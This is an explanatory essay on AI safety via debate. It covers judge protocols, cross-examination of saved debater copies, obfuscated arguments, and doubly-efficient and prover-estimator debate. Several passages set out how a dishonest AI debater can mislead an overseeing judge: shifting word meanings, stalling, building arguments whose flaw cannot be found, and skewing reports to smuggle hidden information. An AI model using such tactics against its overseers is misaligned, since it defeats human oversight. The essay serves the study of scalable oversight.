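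Most of the successful lies involved 8 and 9. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. These pixels were genuine evidence, but to prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would want to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the rules did not allow it.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal just one pixel to the judge. Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says the animal is a dog and the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice then reveals.

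Alice often doesn't need to reveal a pixel to be believed. If she lies about its colour and Bob knows it, he can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth. Many of her statements are therefore credible without being checked, because Bob could have checked them. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they had played it only informally. Evidence also seems to matter in later experiments with text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can help judges who haven't seen a passage by bringing out evidence from it. Debate's advantage over a single adviser with no opponent was smaller in tests on mathematics, coding and logic.

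Chance can make a claim uncheckable even when the judge can see every step. Suppose Alice claims to report a typical run of a weather simulation with random gusts of wind. She could pick the gusts so that each is plausible but the run as a whole is very improbable. Repeatedly splitting her claim would lead the judge to a single gust with nothing wrong with it. Bob might find some quantity that changes implausibly over the whole run, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there always is one. He could also present an equally plausible run with a different ending, but a liar could do the same against an honest report.

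### Debates that end too soon

A judge who can check every relevant fact may still not have time to see enough of them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which each debater can only show the judge one true fact per round. The judge starts with known probabilities and updates them correctly. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the true answer wins because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more fact, the judge's worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is large too.

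For example, the question might be whether an odd number of lamps in a row of ten are lit. Each lamp is as likely to be on as off, and the debate has nine rounds. Alice shows the judge nine of the lamps, while Bob wastes his turns on lamps in another room. The tenth lamp still decides the answer, so after nine rounds the judge has the same even chance of guessing correctly as at the start.

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which one fact seems to refute the correct answer until a second, equally surprising fact shows that it doesn't. Each time the dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to refute the answer, the honest debater has to spend at least one turn explaining why it doesn't. Kovařík and Carey suggest running debates with the speakers in a different order. If this changes the result much, the debate is probably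 not tracking the truth.

Alice could settle the question about the lamps much sooner if the debaters could also make claims about groups of lamps. If Bob wrongly says that the total is even, he has to say whether each half of the row has an odd or even number lit, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. Splitting the row at most four times narrows the dispute to one lamp, which the judge can look at. Kovařík and Carey consider such general claims critical to debate's success. A debater who makes them can be caught contradicting its answer or something else it has said, or can end up making a claim specific enough for the judge to check.

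When even this would take too long, an honest debater would say that the debate can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues show how a debater could sometimes prove that. Suppose the question is who would win a certain game with perfect play, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says that the game will last too long to tell. They play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Bob proves her wrong if he wins within 100 moves. Otherwise, she has proved her claim.

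Judges would need to reward admissions of ignorance, but not too much, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time. People might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and did not, if its opponent could not show that it should have.

### Knowledge that does not come in steps

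*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understands. A judge can sometimes decide correctly without that understanding. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

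Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* discusses another kind of knowledge. People learn to recognise dog breeds by seeing many dogs, and explaining how to do it is probably much harder than showing someone examples. Suppose Alice says that the dog in a photograph is a husky and Bob says that it is a malamute. They may agree about its ears, coat and tail, all of which the judge can see, and still disagree about the breed. Alice's opinion depends on an overall impression formed from thousands of other dogs, so she may have no further subclaim to offer.

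Barnes thinks that a written account of everything an image-recognition system has learned about pictures would be extremely long, and that it is unclear whether words can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Diagrams and sample photographs would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help a person follow what an AI system has learned about how proteins fold. If Lechner and colleagues are right that AI's advantage will come mainly from what it has learned, many important disputes could be of this kind.

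The judge could test the debaters on photographs of dogs whose breeds are on record, and believe whichever did better. This would be evidence of the debaters' skill, but it would not check the claim about this dog. It could also mislead the judge. Barnes describes a collection of photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A system trained on them might learn to say "husky" whenever the lower half of a picture is white. It would do well on more photographs from the same collection, but get a husky on grass wrong.

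## Cross-examination and what a caught contradiction proves

Splitting a dispute into smaller claims works only if each claim keeps one meaning throughout the debate. A debater who can change what a claim meant after the opponent attacks it never has to defend a false claim. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that people often changed their claims this way when debating physics puzzles at OpenAI in the second half of 2019.

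### Debates about physics puzzles

In these trials, people stood in for the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

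Dishonest debaters often avoided answering. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what that meant and added a new question, which Barnes and colleagues interpreted as stalling. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had addressed.

Dishonest debaters also gained control of the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such an account instead of giving their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore had each side present a case of two to four short claims and object to the other side's case. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic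 of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later added a question that debaters could pursue in any round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round? An honest debater could use this question when the opponent's claims were individually true but misleading when taken together.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater has some freedom in how it presents its case. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a later protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses if the opponent catches a large enough error. The debater can skew each report slightly without losing, and these small errors can carry information about something that is not under debate, which adds up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for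 reports that are consistently skewed in the same direction, which limits the problem but does not rule it out.

### The iceberg and its air bubble

One of the puzzles asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, the ice melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. In a debate about an iceberg in a tub, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

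"The iceberg's displacement" can mean at least two things here. Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms and so displaces 900 litres of water, with 800 litres of ice and a 100-litre air bubble below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles until 900 litres of it are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone rises from 800 litres to 900, while the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air it held at the start, stays at 900.

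Suppose Bob is arguing that the water spills over. If Alice attacks his claim that the displacement increases, he says he meant the ice alone, which makes the claim true. If she attacks the step from there to the water spilling over, he says he meant the whole iceberg, which makes the step valid. His argument needs both readings at once. Alice can try to explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably within the space allowed. They compare Bob's tactic to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

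Honest debaters also speak ambiguously, so the judge can't rule against a debater just for doing so. Alice could ask Bob which meaning he intends, and that would be enough if there were only two possible meanings. But some concepts take more text to pin down than the judge has time to read. For those concepts, any answer Bob gives still leaves him more than one reading to choose from.

### Questioning a saved copy

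Barnes and colleagues proposed a form of cross-examination that depends on being able to copy a debater, as one can with an AI system:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system running the debate saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. The debate continues, and the two sides pursue one part of the argument.
3. The opponent may ask the saved copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters. The copy knows nothing of what came later, so it doesn't know which part is under attack.
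4. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters. The opponent may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten.
5. The opponent may show the judge one of these answers in place of an argument. The rest of the questioning takes up none of the judge's time.

Alice can now ask a copy of Bob whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If it usually answers "only the ice", she attacks the inference that the water spills over. If it usually answers "the ice and the air", she attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If Bob later switches to the other meaning, she quotes the copy's answer. So Bob can either commit to every detail in advance, which lets Alice go straight to the flaw, or risk contradicting himself in front of the judge. Unlike a rule against retraction, such as those in Hamblin's games, cross-examination holds Bob to what he meant by his words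 as well as to the words themselves.

Counting prime numbers works the same way. Suppose Bob says there are 5 primes up to 10, with 3 up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The correct total is 4. If "between" includes 5, both smaller counts are right but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. In a similar example from Barnes and colleagues, the copy says that "between" excludes the lower number, and the honest debater then attacks the second count.

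Bob's copy might also refuse to answer, or say the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope Alice can rephrase it and, if that fails, quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. If the copy won't say whether a claim is true, Bob shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. They think a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about how cross-examination would affect training. Bob wants his copies to give the same answer, but he doesn't want Alice to predict it, and Alice may be a copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and a team loses if its members make different moves. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

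No one can save a copy of a person, so the trials needed a substitute. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever a debater explained a term in a way the opponent hadn't expected. Another was to give each debater a teammate who saw the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answered the question. In an early version, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested, a debater could win outright if their teammate could tell which answer came from the opponent and which from the opponent's teammate. A reader pointed out that anyone who was losing should try this, because a blind guess would be right half the time.

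Barnes and colleagues describe cross-examination as promising in several practical examples but give no success rate. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists it among the debate protocols that researchers might improve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term in a newer sense, for the method in which one debater writes out a calculation and the other picks a single step for checking, with no saved copies.

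### Two suspects in separate rooms

According to Barnes and colleagues, saved copies in theory expand the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and such a proof may be far too long to write out in a debate. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

Halving a computer's run, as in the PSPACE theorem, works only if a debater can write down the whole memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too big for that, Bob can only describe it loosely. He then interprets his description as a state that follows from the start when Alice attacks the first half of the run, and as a state that leads to his false result when she attacks the second. After another round or two, the descriptions at both ends are loose as well. They may then have so many possible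 readings that Alice couldn't find which half contains the error with any practical number of questions.

A copy of Bob from before the first round doesn't know which half Alice will attack. She can ask it for any single bit of the memory at any moment in the run. If it gives the same answer to each question more than half the time, its usual answers form a complete history of the run, fixed in advance. Since Bob's result is false, that history contains a wrong step, and Alice steers the debate to it. Bob may then change one of the bits so that the step looks correct, but each time Alice asks the early copy about that bit, it is more likely than not to contradict him. The chance that it would agree with him ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

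The idea comes from work on proofs in which a checker with little computing power questions powerful but untrusted "provers". Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, imagine Scotland Yard interrogating two people suspected of robbing a bank together. Innocent suspects can make their case better in separate rooms, because their stories will agree without any chance to coordinate. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give the police's reason for questioning suspects separately, which is to catch inconsistencies.

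Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, prove that two provers who can't communicate can convince a randomized polynomial-time checker of exactly the "yes" answers to problems in NEXP. A single prover can do this only for problems in PSPACE, because it can adapt each answer to the questions before it. To catch this, the checker asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover only that one. If there are 100 questions and the first prover has tailored even one answer, the checker has at least a 1% chance of finding a mismatch. After 1,000 such rounds, the chance of escaping every time is below one in 20,000.

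A saved copy is like the second suspect, except that it and the debater it came from are the same system at different times. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys a closer parallel, games in which a player can't remember earlier moves. When both players see everything, games with a limited number of moves and a polynomial-time referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. When the player making the claim can't remember earlier moves but the opponent can, they can decide exactly the problems in NEXP. The 2019 rules let either side question copies of the other, so they more closely resemble games in which both players forget, for which Feigenbaum reports only an almost exact result.

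As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains, such results mean that the judge has a strategy that yields the correct answer if the debaters play perfectly. They don't mean that a person could check the answer to a NEXP problem. As in the PSPACE theorem, perfect play takes unlimited computing power. Here it also requires Alice to know how Bob's copies will answer, which Barnes and colleagues justify by saying that the two debaters are copies of each other. One reader objected that each debater might spend its effort on its own side and know little about the other's. A respondent suggested using a single model for both sides, so that they share their internal calculations, but conceded that such details were uncertain.

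### From Bob's contradiction to Alice's answer

Suppose Alice catches Bob in a contradiction. Bob's copy says that "displacement" means the ice alone, but Bob now says it means the ice and the air. The judge learns that Bob changed his story or never had a definite one. This is a reason not to rely on Bob's authority, as a failure in Aristotle's art of examination would be, but the judge can't infer from it what the water does.

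Barnes and colleagues filled the gap with an instruction. Their rules tell the judge that exactly one player is trying to be helpful and make true claims. Elsewhere they say only that at least one debater is perfectly honest. With either version the judge can reason as follows:

1. Alice or Bob is honest and is defending the correct answer.
2. Bob has contradicted himself, so he isn't honest.
3. So Alice is honest, and her answer is correct.

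The argument is valid, and in the trials its first premise was true because the experimenters had given one debater the correct answer. Without that arrangement, the judge needs another reason to believe the premise.

Suppose Alice says that the water level falls and Bob says that it rises, and both are wrong. Alice questions Bob's copy, catches him using "displacement" in two senses and shows the judge. The cross-examination has correctly exposed a flaw in Bob's argument, but a judge who follows the instruction wrongly concludes that the level falls. If Bob had been the better questioner, he might have caught Alice making a similar mistake, and the same judge would have concluded that the level rises.

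Some invented figures show how much the first premise contributes. Suppose the judge initially considers the three possible outcomes equally likely. Suppose also that questioning catches a debater in a contradiction 60% of the time if their answer is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right, independently of whether the other debater is caught.

| What the judge has seen | Level falls (Alice) | Level rises (Bob) | Level stays the same |
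|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bob caught, Alice not questioned | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| Bob caught, Alice questioned but not caught | 66% | 5% | 29% |

Catching Bob in a contradiction supports the answer nobody defended as much as it supports Alice's. If one of the two debaters had to be right, it would raise Alice's chances from 50% to 86%. If Alice survives her own cross-examination, that is evidence for her answer in particular. But that evidence is only as good as Bob's questions, and a judge who can't assess the physics may not be able to assess his questions either.

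One debater must be right if Bob defends only the claim that Alice is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a judge instruction of this kind for mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Alice wins if her original final answer is correct, and Bob wins if it is not. Bob doesn't speak in this version. But a verdict for Bob is less informative under this rule. If Alice says that the level falls and loses, the judge still doesn't know whether it rises or stays the same.

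Barnes and Christiano found it hard to say whether some claims are true, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, so they asked the judge which of two answers is better instead. A judge can often decide this even when both answers are wrong, so a verdict that Alice's answer is better doesn't establish that it is true.

Barnes and colleagues knew that their assumption might be false in a given debate, and they defended it as a rule for training. Like Irving and colleagues, they reasoned that honesty is the best strategy if it beats every dishonest one, however the judge rules when both debaters lie. This is a good defence of the rule as an incentive, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a single verdict to find out about the ice. Barnes and colleagues also saw that early in training the debaters might both be dishonest, and a judge who rewarded only perfect honesty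 would give them no reason to become slightly more honest. A reader replied that the debater who lies more would usually get caught first, provided that judges punish lies even on minor points.

### Honest debaters who give different answers

Honest debaters can contradict themselves too. Suppose copies of Alice misread a question 5% of the time. If Bob asks ten times and may choose which answer to quote, he has about a 40% chance of getting at least one that conflicts with what she said. A judge who treats every inconsistency as proof of a lie will often reject a true answer. Showing the judge how often the copies gave each answer would help. One different reply in ten looks like a misreading, while an even split suggests that the debater had no settled meaning.

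Other differences come from vague words. Suppose Bob asks Alice's copies whether the slush around the iceberg counts as part of it. Some say yes and some say no, because her argument didn't require her to decide. The slush floats, so it also displaces its own weight of water, and the level stays the same either way. A judge can test an inconsistency by asking whether the argument works when the word keeps one meaning throughout. Whether or not the slush counts as part of the iceberg, Alice's argument works and Bob's argument about displacement fails.

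Sometimes the question is vague. If Alice says that viruses are alive and Bob says that they are not, each may be caught in a contradiction about what "alive" means. Refuting one does not support the other, because the word may not be precise enough to settle whether viruses are alive. Barnes and colleagues had this problem with several physics puzzles that had seemed promising but allowed a reasonable case for a different answer. In later trials, debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the puzzle meant. This person knew no more physics than the judge and did not see the debate or the answer.

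*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires believing that a claim is false, and that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. Such a debater might improvise and contradict itself, and the judge would then reject the truth. A debater assigned the false answer may believe it, and its copies may then explain every term the same way. Questioning them would clarify what its claims mean without producing a contradiction, and Alice would still have to find out which claim is false.

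## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Alice may know that Bob's argument contains a mistake without being able to say where. She didn't have this problem when they debated prime numbers, because she could count the primes in any part of the range and compare her count with his. The judge's reasons for trusting the verdict depended on the honest debater being able to find a false subclaim whenever a claim is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded from the physics debates that honest debaters often can't. They call a large argument for a false answer an "obfuscated argument" when it goes wrong at only a few steps and neither debater knows which.

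### A number with unknown factors

One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether this number is prime. Alice says that it has smaller prime factors, and Bob says that it is prime.

Alice can be sure she is right without knowing either factor. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2<sup>n</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 2. Dividing 2<sup>15</sup>, which is 32,768, by 15 leaves 8, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation shows this without producing its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run a refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, on RSA-2048 in well under a second. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to find the factors.

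In early December 2026, the factors of RSA-2048 were still unknown. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked it, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported no public evidence for the claim. On 5 December, Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, wrote that no AI laboratory had announced or demonstrated a break, although AI companies had told US agencies of findings that affect some cryptography now in use. The largest number of this kind publicly factored is RSA-896, with 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists its two prime factors, found with Claude that September. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

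Bob can argue that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain number X and none from X up to its square root. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so his reasoning is valid, but exactly one of his two claims is false and Alice doesn't know which. When she picks one, he splits that range and makes the same claim about each half. After about a thousand splits, a single number remains, and the judge can divide RSA-2048 by it. If Alice could pick the false claim every time, that number would be a factor, and she would have factored RSA-2048. If she guesses, her chance of ending at the factor is below 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>, so the judge almost certainly finds a remainder and rules for Bob.

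Bob doesn't know where his mistake is either. He can run the same test as Alice, so he also knows that there is one.

### What the judge hears

Alice's honest reply is "One of your steps is wrong, but I can't tell you which." Bob can say the same about her case. She has to show that the primality test is reliable, so she proves a lemma and then proves that the test works if the lemma is true. Bob says one of these proofs contains a mistake. If she breaks them into smaller steps, he says each step is probably correct but one of them is wrong.

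A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns very little about whether it is correct. Suppose Alice and Bob each give an argument with a thousand steps, and the only mistake is in one of Bob's. If the judge checks ten random steps from each argument, all ten of Alice's will be correct, and there is a 99% chance that all ten of Bob's will be too. So if the judge initially thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being free of mistakes, finding ten correct steps raises that chance only to 50.3%. The judge would have to check 500 of Bob's steps to have a 50% chance of finding his mistake.

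Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate. One reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check all of Alice's proof. Alice might also convince the judge that a mistake in her proof would be easy to find, unlike the factors of a large number. Bob's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that her proof is correct, but her failure to find a factor would not be evidence that none exists.

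The serious cases are the ones where Alice can't explain such a difference to the judge. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had around 30 steps each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

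An expert may well suspect the way Bob has set up the problem. But if her reason is that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, the judge can't check it. Asking whether a debater reached the answer by the argument they gave doesn't help either, because an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson.

The evidence from these trials is limited. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told that no one had done so systematically. Barnes and Christiano report only that they saw no easy way to find the flaws short of checking every step.

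### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With it, Alice could factor RSA-2048, and she could find the false half of any calculation by running all of it herself. But a calculation in PSPACE can take exponentially many steps. If Alice can't run that many, she may not know whether the memory state Bob writes down for the midpoint is correct.

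Producing an argument can be much easier than finding its flaw, so a debate can be unfair even when both debaters have the same computational limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a dishonest debater who can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. A problem is in MA if every "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time with a small chance of error. An adviser with no opponent could give the judge such a proof, so if they are right, a second debater might still save the judge time but would no longer let the judge settle more questions.

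Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that an AI system could use its own concepts to find the weak point in an argument too long for anyone to write out. But concepts that make a question easy may not help with an argument that someone else has built from different ones. They now suspect that people can trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen steps would reveal a flaw. The argument must therefore be short or remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

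### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires arguments short enough to write out. In its simplest protocol, as in the debate about the circuit of logic gates, the defender writes out every step, the challenger disputes one, and the judge checks only that one.

Bob's argument about RSA-2048 is useless here because he would need to write a line for every possible factor, and there are far more of those than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alice's test takes only a few thousand multiplications, so she can write them all out, along with the proof that the test works. If Bob says that one of her steps is wrong, he has to say which one.

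The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do too much work. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is not much more than T. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because the honest debater can check a finished text from beginning to end and find any wrong step, however much computing power went into writing it.

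One intended use of debate is checking contracts. Suppose an AI system drafts a 500-clause contract in which one misplaced comma could cost a company millions. The challenger reads every clause and names one it says is faulty, and a person reads only that clause.

The paper calls this cross-examination, because the rules also let debaters question separate copies of each other and let the judge skip most of the text. Another version drops these rules and repeatedly halves the calculation, as in the PSPACE debate. The judge must then read more, roughly in proportion to the memory the calculation uses.

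People often disagree about whether a clause is clear or a study is flawed, so a third version treats each human judgement as partly a matter of chance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the defender leaves out a study as flawed, it must estimate the share of people who would agree, say three quarters. If the challenger objects, the organisers ask a sample of people, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning, which repeated debates can raise.

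This version works well only if small errors in these estimates cannot add up to a large error in the answer. In the theorem, a number K measures this risk. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. K is low for an average of many yes-or-no judgements, because changing a few hardly affects the average, but high when the answer depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, because changing one judgement reverses it. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with the square of K.

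All these versions save a person from reading an argument of a million steps, but one debater still has to produce every step and the other has to check them. An AI system may also reach a correct answer by a calculation that nobody could turn into a human-readable argument of manageable length. The theorems assume that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, since Alice has to know which step a person would reject.

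### Estimating instead of objecting

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

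Suppose Bob divides the possible factors of RSA-2048, up to its square root, into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Alice answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. By her account, each claim has a 90% chance of being true, but they can't all be true. To gain anything, Bob must pick a range and say whether her 90% is too high or too low. If he says "too low", he gains 10 points if the range has no factor and loses 90 if it has one. Nine of the ten ranges have no factor, so he gains nothing on average unless he knows more than Alice about where the factor is.

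A full debate goes through several rounds:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for that answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using those probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger claim. The prover gains if the result departs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it departs in the other.
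5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more probable the estimator considers the prover's answer.

Step 4 catches an estimator who contradicts an earlier estimate. Suppose Alice is now the prover and defends a true claim, and Bob gives it a probability of 10%. She says this is too low. If he then gives high probabilities to her subclaims, they conflict with his 10%, and she gains. If he gives a low probability to a true subclaim, she picks that subclaim and he faces the same choice again in the next round, and so on until a human judgement contradicts him. The stakes rise each round, so her eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

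Bob can still escape if Alice's claim depends on a hundred subclaims that must all be true. He says that each is 99% likely to be true but that one of them is false. This fits his low estimate for the whole claim, and he is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice has almost nothing to gain. Alice honestly gave the same kind of answer about the factors of RSA-2048, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

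Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the answer to the larger claim then has a probability of at most ρ times ε of being wrong. For the hundred subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. (An earlier preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the six authors found and corrected the error.)

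If Alice can answer every subclaim and knows a stable way to break down the question, she can earn the reward for a correct answer whatever Bob does. When Bob is the prover, some estimator can hold his average reward, for any strategy he uses, to roughly what he should earn for his share of correct answers. The estimator needs more computing power than Bob, though not vastly more. This part of the theorem does not require stability, so Bob can't gain by making his arguments fragile.

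Because the average covers many questions, training could lead a prover to answer nearly all of them correctly while the judge's payoff on any one question remains an unreliable guide to the truth. The estimator's strategy also has to suit the prover it faces. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

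Finding a good estimator may be difficult in practice. The proof describes a procedure for building one, but the procedure uses the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

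### Checking one paper at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of problems without asking anyone for probabilities. Suppose there are 99 papers on the statistical assumption in their example, and the assumption counts as justified if at least 50 of them support it. Bob says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so Bob has misreported at least 17. Alice doesn't need to know which ones. If she picks one of the 66 at random, she has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a misreported paper. If she picks ten, she has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

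Now suppose Bob says that only 50 papers support the assumption. If he misreported just one, a random pick has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and ten picks have a 20% chance. The protocol lets Alice object that Bob's claim is too fragile, and he then loses even if the claim is true.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. When Bob reports 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, but when he reports 50, any one of them is enough. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight the subclaims can have if each weight is zero or more and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

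| Bob's report | Smallest sensitive block | Weights | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support, majority needed | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support, majority needed | Any 1 of the 50 | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| 99 of 99 subclaims are true, all needed | Any 1 of the 99 | 1 for each of the 99 | 99 |

Alice can also use the weights to choose a subclaim. If Bob's conclusion is false, his false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1. If Alice picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, her chance of picking a false answer is at least 1 divided by the total weight. A breakdown is ρ-stable in the sense of Brown-Cohen and colleagues exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated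 with the correct answers, is at most ρ.

The debate repeats this procedure at each level:

1. The defender breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If these answers don't imply the defender's answer to the larger claim, under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, the defender loses.
2. The challenger calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above a set limit ρ, the defender loses.
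3. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and the debate moves to it.
4. After d rounds the judge checks the final claim. The defender wins if the answer to it is correct.

If Bob starts with a false answer, each pick has a chance of at least 1/ρ of leading to another false one. The judge therefore catches him with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Searching the whole argument would mean checking q<sup>d</sup> final claims. If every round is like the report of 66 papers out of 99, ρ can be 4 and q is 99:

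| Rounds (d) | 4<sup>d</sup> | 99<sup>d</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 9,509,900,499 |

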